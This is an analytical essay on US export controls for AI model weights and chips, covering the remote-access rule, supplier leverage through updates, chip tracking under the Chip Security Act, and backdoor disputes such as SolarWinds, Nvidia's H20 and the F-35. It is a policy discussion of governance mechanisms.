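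Published weights stayed outside the entry, because American export rules generally do not apply to published software and technology. A company could therefore have avoided the control by taking a strong open model and training it further in private, so BIS set a separate limit for closed models built on open ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this limit as the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If that model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ of its own, a generous allowance for fine-tuning, before the entry covered the result.

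Another exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open one, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, criticises this as a ratchet, because each improvement in open models frees more closed ones from control. BIS's reasoning seems sound for general ability, but less so for a closed model with an unusual speciality. The exemption also meant that a developer could take a competitor's weights off the list by publishing a more powerful open model, even though the competitor's weights had not changed.

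BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied American controls to model weights produced in certain foreign facilities, including the weights of models that someone had trained further or modified. For transfers, it favoured companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries, and ArentFox Schiff describes a presumption of denial everywhere else.

The *Framework* imposed "no new restrictions" on the use of models through applications or programming interfaces (the connections by which one company's software calls on another's). BIS wanted people around the world to keep using American models, and hoped that controlling the physical location of weights and large chip clusters would be enough. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to store its best model on a server in most foreign countries, but could have improved that model every week for customers in the same countries from a server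 at home. This strongly supports the view that hosted services escape the rules, because the government left them out on purpose.

The entry never had any practical effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty over whether parts of the rule were still valid. 4E091 stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new interim final rule took effect and removed it along with most of the rest of the rule.

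Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so there is no record of whether developers would have counted their operations honestly or whether officials could have checked. For now the American list has no entry specifically for AI model weights. Weights can still need a licence if they fit another entry, so it again matters what a model was specially designed to do.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

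The November 2026 rule addressed a different gap, in the hardware controls. American law restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but according to Wiley's alert it did not stop a data centre in a third country from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese company over the internet. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole. BIS (2026) admitted much the same in its press release, which presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

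The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows that they will go into a data centre serving companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt.

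The requirement applies once the data centre provides these customers with more than 12,000,000 of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main list entry for AI chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, so 2,500 chips at that level would reach the limit, as would several hundred of the strongest chips.

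This is a lot of computing power, but little by the standards of the largest AI developers. At 16 bits, which is common in training, 12,000,000 TPP is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A customer using all of it continuously would need a little over four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations of the old weights entry. In a month, though, the customer could do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to retrain a vehicle-recognition model.

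An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Two linked sites that each provide 7,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies exceed the limit together, though each would probably be under it if they ran as truly separate businesses. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate from the rest, and some operators may well redesign their networks with the threshold in mind.

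American export rules normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. BIS also removed this exemption for servers built abroad around one of these chips.

The clause on change of use matters most for later changes. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys its chips for local banks and, two years later, starts renting them to a Chinese AI company in quantities above the limit. Nothing crosses a border and the chips are the same, but American export law treats some changes of use within a foreign country as transfers in their own right. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer therefore needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

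Data centres that were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the clause may end up in court. The penalty is practical because American officials cannot easily remove chips from a building in Johor, but they can make it hard for the owner to buy the next generation.

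Enforcement still depends on companies looking into their own customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the requirement for "robust due diligence", which covers indirect ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. It added a general licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there could end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

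### A better model on the same chips

Section 744.24 shows that a government can regulate what happens after delivery. But it does little to control improvements to a model, because it measures computing power. If a data centre replaces the model on its chips with one that is twice as good, its TPP stays the same. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can download a new open-weight model every month and train it as it likes. An American developer that serves foreign customers from chips that never left the United States seems to be outside the section, because nobody has exported the hardware.

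It is less clear whether the rule applies when a developer runs its own model on chips in Singapore and sells the answers to a Chinese company. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and selling answers might count as indirect access. Even then, whether the rule applied would depend on the volume of computing, not on weekly improvements to the model.

The rule does depend on software in one respect. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, because it saw no comparable threat in them. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents a large number of chips for recommendations and then uses them to train a language model. The customer, the chips and the TPP are unchanged, and the new program alone creates the need for a licence. This is about as close as American law comes to controlling a capability update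 on hardware already abroad. But it depends on what the customer is running, which providers told BIS in 2008 they could not see.

The section doesn't affect the border guard, because the drone's own computer is far too small to matter and a hosted service that labels the drone's pictures would use only a tiny part of the limit.

### Controls on use

The main reply to this view is that export controls have never relied only on lists of controlled items. End-use controls can apply to a service even when the service is not an export. In the same 2009 letter that put rented computing power outside the regulations, BIS warned that Americans still need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot ignore strong signs. A company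 that hosts a design program for a customer it knows is building missiles could therefore break the law even if it sends the customer no files.

This works for the worst cases and for providers who know their customers. It does much less for the border guard's drone, because finding lorries or even launchers is not obviously part of a missile or chemical weapons project. It also fits badly with the rest of the letter, which freed providers from asking about nationality and accepted that they might not see the programs in use. Providers with no duty to check will seldom know much about their customers or how they use the programs.

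Licence conditions can fill part of this gap. In January 2026 BIS set terms for some advanced chip exports that require the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Such terms let officials influence use long after delivery. But they bind only people who needed a licence, so they do not cover an item that was below the threshold when the supplier sold it.

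Defenders of the present rules can also say that much of the gap is deliberate. Brockmann warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development, and this applies even more to updates, because each model may have dozens of versions. A licensing office that takes weeks to process an application could not review them all. Even when BIS was trying to control model weights, it wanted to leave most AI technology uncontrolled. These are good reasons to accept that some general-purpose models will improve without government approval.

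Hosted software is treated differently because the definition of export depends on whether the customer receives a copy. An American company may well need a licence to send a program that steers a listed drone to a foreign border guard. Under the BIS opinions, it exports no software if it runs the same program on its own server and steers the drone from there, even if it improves the program every week. Worries about trade do not explain this difference. The program is narrow, few ordinary businesses would notice if officials controlled it more tightly, and the company knows who the customer is because it sends the bills.

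## The view that supplier control of updates is useful leverage

A company that can update a drone's software after delivery can also withhold updates. Supporters of using this as leverage think it makes up for some of the gaps in export law. Under an ordinary licence, officials decide before the sale how far to trust a customer, and they can do little about equipment already abroad if they approve the wrong buyer. If they refuse a trustworthy buyer, such as an honest border guard, that buyer goes without drones or gets them from a country with laxer rules.

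Supplier update control is the supplier's continuing power to grant, refuse, change or withdraw software, keys or access. It reduces the harm from a wrong approval. Suppose officials see a one in ten chance that a country's border guard will lend its drones to an army that attacks civilians. They might well refuse the sale if the supplier would have no control afterwards, but approve it if the supplier could end its support soon after learning of the loan. The supplier would then make a sale it would otherwise lose.

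Supplier control of updates can also help the buyer. A buyer that will need future updates has something to lose if it breaks a promise to behave well, so its promise is more credible than one from a buyer that needs nothing more from its supplier. Even a buyer that resents this control may be better off accepting it if the alternative is no sale.

### What leverage depends on

The buyer must want the next update and have no good substitute for it. It must also expect the supplier to refuse the update if it breaks the terms, and to send it if it keeps them. A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Let V be the value of future updates to the buyer, over and above the best substitute, and let G be what the buyer would gain by breaking the terms. Let k be the chance of getting the updates if it keeps the terms, and b the chance of getting them anyway if it breaks them. A buyer that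 cares only about costs and benefits keeps the terms when

(k − b) × V > G

Suppose the next few years of updates are worth €2 million more to the border guard than anything a local software firm could write, and lending the drones to the army would bring it €1 million in favours. The border guard thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the updates if it keeps the terms and a 30% chance if it breaks them, because the company may not find out or may not dare to refuse. Keeping the terms raises its chance by 60 percentage points, which is worth €1.2 million, so it doesn't lend out the drones. If the local firm improves and the updates' extra value falls to €1.5 million, keeping the terms is worth only €900,000, and the border guard lends out the drones.

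In the model, a supplier can also lose leverage by being too quick to cut customers off. If the border guard suspects that the company's government will block updates in some unrelated trade dispute, k might fall from 90% to 60%. Keeping the terms would then be worth €600,000, less than breaking them. A threat works only if buyers also believe the supplier's promise to keep supplying, and they judge both largely by how the supplier has treated other customers.

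Some buyers need updates much more than others. A hosted service gives the supplier the most leverage because the supplier can shut it off immediately. A vehicle-recognition model that runs on a drone keeps working without updates but slowly goes out of date as new types of vehicle appear. An AI chip can run for years on the software it came with, so the supplier probably has more leverage over its owner through future chip sales than through updates.

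Refusing bug fixes is a poor threat, because it leaves the customer's equipment open to hackers who have nothing to do with the dispute. A supplier could send bug fixes to everyone and withhold only capability updates, although machine learning makes the two hard to separate.

The supplier also has to find out that the buyer has broken the terms. A border guard agency that lends its drones to the army, for example, is unlikely to tell the supplier.

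### Export variants of weapons

Arms makers used a cruder form of control long before they could send software over a network. They built export variants of weapons, which had less capable parts or lacked some functions. The Soviet Union, for example, sold foreign armies T-72 tanks with weaker armour than the T-72s its own army used. Export variants let a government sell to customers it did not fully trust, and they limited what an enemy could learn about the original by capturing an exported weapon.

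Weaker armour on an export variant gives the seller no leverage after delivery, because the seller cannot offer to thicken it in return for good behaviour. The seller can still withhold spare parts and ammunition, which matter a lot in a long war. Software makes export variants more flexible, because a manufacturer can build the same radar for every customer, load different programs and lift a restriction years later. The drone company could likewise sell identical drones to everyone and supply the model that finds air-defence launchers only to customers whose governments it trusts.

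Anti-tamper features make it harder for a buyer to open a weapon and copy or change what is inside. A manufacturer might encrypt the software in a missile's memory, or fit a sensor that erases the decryption keys when someone opens the casing. Besides protecting secrets, these features help preserve the supplier's leverage, because a buyer that can rewrite the software on its own doesn't need the supplier's next version.

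### How a supplier keeps control

The basic mechanism is signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of each new version and uses a secret key to turn it into a digital signature. The device holds a matching public key, ideally in memory that nobody can alter. Each time it starts, it recalculates the fingerprint, checks it against the signature and runs the firmware only if they match. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so only the holder of the secret key can produce firmware that the device will accept. Many devices also keep a counter that only goes up, which stops the owner from going back to an older version.

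Manufacturers sign firmware mainly to keep hackers out, and leverage is a side effect. Signing lets a supplier withhold improvements, but the equipment keeps working as it did when delivered.

An expiring licence goes further. The supplier signs a message that names one device and gives an end date. The device checks that the signature is valid and that the message names it, and it slows down or stops after the end date. Because the owner might turn back the clock, a designer may prefer to limit running hours or calculations with a tamper-resistant counter. The customer can load each renewal from a memory stick, so the device doesn't need an internet connection.

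With expiry, a device stops working unless it gets a renewal that only the supplier can make, so a smuggler can't get around it by keeping the device offline. Staying offline does defeat a kill switch, because the remote command to turn the device off never arrives. The drawback of expiry is that honest customers also lose the use of their equipment if the supplier goes bankrupt or its licensing office makes a mistake.

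Suppliers can also issue unlocking keys only to approved users, and generate each key from one device's serial number. The drone company could raise the frame rate on six of the border guard's cameras for a flood season, using keys that expire in the spring.

Timed signals can check where a device is. A server at a known place sends the device a random number, the device signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a device that replies in 6 milliseconds must be within about 600 km of the server. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the device could be no more than 900 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the device could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

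The device can seem farther away than it is by answering slowly, but it cannot seem nearer. Slow networks will therefore raise false alarms, and the operator needs a server fairly close to every approved site. The random number prevents a smuggler from replaying an old answer. The secret key should prevent an accomplice in Singapore from answering on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, unless the smuggler copies the key out of the chip.

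### Early proposals for AI chips

Two proposals from January 2024 applied these ideas to AI chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building on security features that many chips already had. They warned that these features would need much stronger protection before anyone relied on them against a capable attacker.

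*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described two designs. In "offline licensing", a chip would need a renewed licence to keep working. In the "fixed set" design, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a set group of other chips, so a customer could run AI models but would struggle to build a large cluster to train them. The paper presented such designs as a possible way to exempt some chips from export licensing. This is the clearest form of the argument for leverage, because the buyer accepts a limit in return for a chip it could not otherwise easily buy.

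### Tracking a chip and disabling it

A chip smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen does the same calculations in both places, even if its location is tracked. Tracking helps only if someone acts on the location data, for example if BIS opens an investigation or the manufacturer refuses the next order. Remote disabling and expiring licences reduce the chip's capability directly.

| Mechanism | What the supplier can do after delivery | Effect on capability |
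|---|---|---|
| Location check | Learn roughly where the equipment is | None |
| Signed firmware | Send or withhold new versions | None until the supplier sends one |
| Key for one device | Turn on a built-in feature | Rises |
| Expiring licence | Decline to renew it | Falls or stops at the end date |
| Remote disabling | Send a command to stop the equipment | Stops if the command arrives |

Some customers object to tracking because it can reveal where they keep their computers. Disabling adds the risk that a mistake, a political dispute or someone with a stolen key shuts down a data centre.

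Tracking also says nothing about who is using the chip, which is why BIS needed its separate rule on remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, is the most advanced attempt to put such ideas into law. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's statement of 26 March 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, Brian Mast, the chairman, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, also presents the bill as a way to make existing export controls work better.

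*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, would add a version of the bill to the House's annual defence authorisation bill. It would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to ensure that every covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, has a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo or to another country that the Secretary names. The requirement would cover AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers containing them, but not the small computers in drones.

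The "mechanism" can be a regular inspection or stocktaking at the customer's site. It can also be a regular statement that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American-headquartered company or another body that the Secretary considers reliable. The company has to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, so this option suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad. A third option is "ping-based location verification", the timed-signal check. The Secretary may also accept anything else that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

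The act could therefore take effect without any new software on a chip if the Secretary decided that having a person check serial numbers against a list was enough. Even if the Secretary chooses pings, the June text doesn't direct officials to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a short post on the LessWrong forum by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, criticises the word "periodic" in the committee's version. A data centre that knows roughly when inspectors are coming can move incriminating evidence beforehand, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, like those that nuclear inspectors make. The criticism seems right. The June text keeps the word, though the Secretary could presumably order random visits anyway.

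Rehman also complains about the timeline. The May 2025 bill gave 180 days for the basic mechanisms, and the March 2026 version extended this to a year. If Congress passed the June text at the end of 2026, the Secretary would report on possible mechanisms by about July 2027, propose regulations by about September and apply them by the end of the year. A study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and the Secretary would then have up to two years to require them, though the text says only that the Secretary "may" do so. The stronger mechanisms might therefore not be compulsory until the end of 2030, which is a long time for AI chips because they improve quickly.

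The stronger mechanisms covered by the later studies would matter most for leverage, because they are meant to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. The Secretary must also estimate what it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale. This estimate is useful because a mechanism that costs more to break than the smuggled chips are worth will deter most smugglers, even if a rich government could break it.

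The June text deals mostly with tracking. Under a clause on interpretation, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside an approved area.) The clause removes any duty to require a kill switch but does not ban requiring one. A future Secretary might argue that the power remains, because the list of possible mechanisms is open-ended. Opponents could reply that a required mechanism has to help verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which a kill switch alone does not do.

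A chip that failed its location check would keep working. The final regulations may require companies to report such failures to BIS, along with evidence of tampering. Rehman quotes a stronger version from March that required the regulations to include this duty. The text would also let officials keep a record of each chip's location and user, but would not require it.

The drafters seem to have understood that leverage depends on the buyer having no good substitute. The Secretary would assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. The Secretary could waive the requirements only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with a large enough supply of uncontrolled foreign chips. In the model, V falls as Chinese chips improve, and beyond some point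 tracking American chips only drives customers to buy Chinese ones.

The drafters gave less attention to rewarding compliance. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) includes a finding that security mechanisms may help detect smuggling and so allow more flexible controls, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The June version calls for recommendations from the Secretary on loosening controls for chips that have the mechanisms, but does not require any loosening. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur could therefore install everything Washington asked for and still wait as long as before for its licence.

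By the summer of 2026 the bill had become part of the negotiations over the annual defence authorisation bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) reports that the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to include it in July, with two other measures against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By late August the three measures were in the Senate's version, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them in the final bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

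On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but Congress had still not settled the matter that day. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes Darrell West, a Brookings Institution researcher, who thinks President Trump would have to sign a defence bill that contained them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing.

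### Whether chips can report their location

The chip industry's objection is partly technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, remembers Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

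This is weak evidence by itself, because it is one sponsor's memory of a conversation. Foster acknowledges that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The two statements may also be compatible, because a timed signal from a cooperative customer's chip is fairly easy to arrange, while a signal that a determined smuggler cannot fake is much harder. The June text requires the easier version at first, using techniques already feasible, and allows inspections where pings don't work.

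Better evidence came on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips in data centres, presumably a small share of those Nvidia has sold. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it judges location partly from how long communications take and partly from data the servers report about themselves. So a form of the timed-signal check already runs on ordinary chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and also uses cryptography to check that chips are intact.

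The software depends on the customer's cooperation. A smuggler can buy chips through a respectable-looking company and never install the software, or remove it before shipping the machines to China. If a chip stops reporting, Nvidia at least has a reason to send someone to look, and the company says it will continue its checks at customers' sites. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

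Nvidia's leverage comes from future sales. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for chips. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced more compliance work, and worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Both reactions fit the model, because the seller would accept tracking in the hope of approval, and will lose that hope if tracked customers are treated like everyone else.

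Congressman Foster wants to go beyond tracking, and intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. If the check worked, a smuggled chip would be useless, because the smuggler could not get a licence for it. But every legitimate data centre abroad would also depend on permission from the United States to run machines it had already paid for.

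## The view that supplier control is a backdoor

Buyers have less reason to welcome supplier control. The border guard has paid for its drones and will take the blame if they fail, yet a company abroad, or that company's government, can decide what they do next year. Critics call this a backdoor, meaning a hidden or reserved means of access to a system that its owner does not control. Although the word suggests a secret, many critics also object to disclosed arrangements, because a border guard that read about an off switch in the contract can still lose its drones if the supplier uses it.

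### What the buyer cannot check

A drone that accepts signed updates checks who signed the file and then runs whatever is in it. The file could improve the model that recognises vehicles, but it could also stop the drone from taking off, send a copy of every picture to someone else, or make the model overlook one type of lorry. The border guard would notice a grounded fleet within the hour, but might take years to notice that the drones were missing those lorries.

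The company may not want to do any of this. But the buyer also has to trust anyone who could make the company do it, such as a new owner or an intelligence service that can legally give secret orders.

Testing can easily miss a backdoor. Suppose a drone's software contains a hidden command that disables the drone when it receives a particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Reading the software is more promising, but suppliers usually deliver object code, which is slow to analyse, and an update may change the software after a tester has analysed it. A supplier with no backdoor therefore has no easy way to prove it, and a buyer or its government can make the accusation without evidence.

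Security engineers also object that even an honest supplier's signing key can be stolen. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing it each year, the chance over the drone's ten-year life is almost 10%, and a single theft would expose every customer at once. A weapon or chip with no update channel can also have flaws, but attackers have to find and exploit them one machine at a time.

### An attack through a trusted update

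The best-known case is the SolarWinds compromise of 2020. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their computer networks. Attackers, whom the American government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the machines SolarWinds used to turn Orion's source code into object code. They planted a program that, when SolarWinds built a new version of Orion, replaced one source file with theirs and then restored the original. SolarWinds then signed the result and published it as a normal update.

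About 18,000 customers installed an infected Orion update. The added code lay dormant for up to two weeks and then contacted the attackers, disguising its messages as ordinary Orion traffic. The attackers chose about a hundred companies and nine American federal agencies for further intrusion. Nobody raised the alarm until December 2020, about nine months after the first infected update, when the security firm FireEye found that it was a victim.

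Every customer's signature check passed because the signature was genuine, and only customers who updated promptly were exposed. The case supports the engineers' point that a supplier's good intentions are not enough, but it does not show that buyers should refuse updates, since attackers also exploit old, unpatched flaws. China's Ministry of State Security advised readers to update their operating systems regularly even in a July 2025 warning about foreign backdoors.

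### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

The H20 is a slower AI chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives an English text of the notice. The regulator's two main grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also mentioned serious security problems without describing any. None of this is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, but it suggests that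 proposals for using chips as leverage can reduce trust in a supplier before anyone has built the proposed features.

Asia Times quotes Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist, who argued that a backdoor is technically possible because all Nvidia's computing chips have private areas of encrypted data. Another argument, attributed to Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, was that someone could plant malicious code while making, packaging or testing a chip, and that Chinese users would struggle to detect it. Both arguments apply to almost any complex chip, including Chinese ones. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

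Another commentary, which demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, got worldwide attention because news outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The China Media Project found that the newspaper never printed it. One of the newspaper's editors had posted it on the social media app WeChat, in a chatty style meant to encourage sharing. It was official only in a looser sense, and weaker evidence of what China's leaders thought than a printed article would have been.

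Nvidia denied the charge the same day. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, then repeated the denial at more length in a blog post. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He spent much of it arguing against American policymakers who wanted to require them. So Nvidia and the Chinese regulator disagreed about what was in the H20, but largely agreed that a remote off switch would endanger the chip's owner.

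Reber argued on engineering grounds that a kill switch is a single point of failure that the user can't remove, whereas good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring down a system. Nvidia's chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so anyone who stole control of the switch could do a lot of harm. Reber compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

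The post's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. Two government agencies each held half of a copy of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that identified a chip's key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected this data, and a random forgery passes it once in 65,536 tries on average. Few people wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it.

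The comparison with Clipper is only partly apt. Blaze's method let users escape the government's access, but it didn't let strangers listen in. Clipper is good evidence that customers avoid products with reserved access and that even expert designers can get such access wrong. SolarWinds is much better evidence that a privileged channel helps attackers.

### What happened to Chinese purchases

Over the following weeks Beijing discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, but did not ban it, according to Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025). In some official letters to companies, officials asked whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware, which suggests that the officials had no proof of such problems. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip*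 (2025) reports that the regulator told more than a dozen technology firms to halt purchases. Nvidia had reportedly stopped H20 production by late August, according to Ren's *China Gets Closer to Finding Its Own Nvidia* (2025).

Much the same happened with a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. President Trump agreed to allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and Washington began considering applications one by one in January 2026. The first H200s reached mainland China only in August, under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By early November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

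Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

It is hard to tell how much of this was about backdoors. The Gulf Times article gives Beijing two motives: it feared tracking and remote shutdown, and it wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers. Reports on the H200 mostly stress the second. Chinese technology companies wanted Nvidia's chips throughout. If the security fear was widespread among engineers, it was evidently not strong enough to put them off, and it took their government to stop them. But the two motives support each other, because a country has a reason to develop its own chips if it expects a foreign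 supplier to cut it off, whether with a secret command or by refusing the next shipment, as Washington did in April 2025.

The fear of remote shutdown has also become more plausible since then. Congressman Foster wants to require operating licences that would give American officials much the same power over chips abroad that the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of building into them.

### The F-35 and the missing kill switch

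In March 2025 the United States abruptly paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35 stealth fighters it had sold to many of its allies.

Several governments disputed the claim that the F-35 has a kill switch. Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said he had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence ministry said that outsiders could not block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reports that the Pentagon office that runs the programme said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch". *About the F-35*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists Britain, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland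 and the Czech Republic among the countries that agree.

These denials are probably true, but they only address whether a kill switch exists. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one and argued that hobbling the jets would not require it, because almost every operator depends on American support in several ways.

Before a mission, crews load mission data files onto the jet. The files include descriptions of enemy radars and air defences, which the aircraft uses to recognise them and plot a route that keeps it hard to detect. A unit in the United States programs and tests the files for foreign customers, who pay for the work. American policy does not allow those customers to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The files reach the jet through ALIS, a logistics network that also handles maintenance and spare parts and is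 being replaced by ODIN. Many electronic components are sealed, so the owner has to send them to approved facilities for repair.

A remote switch would disable every aircraft immediately, whereas cutting off support works slowly and leaves the owner in control of the aircraft in the meantime. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without software updates could still fly, but would be "much more likely to be shot down", and that without spare parts they would not fly for long. A country could therefore fight for a few days or weeks on the data and parts it already had. That delay matters a great deal in a surprise attack, but much less in a war that lasts years.

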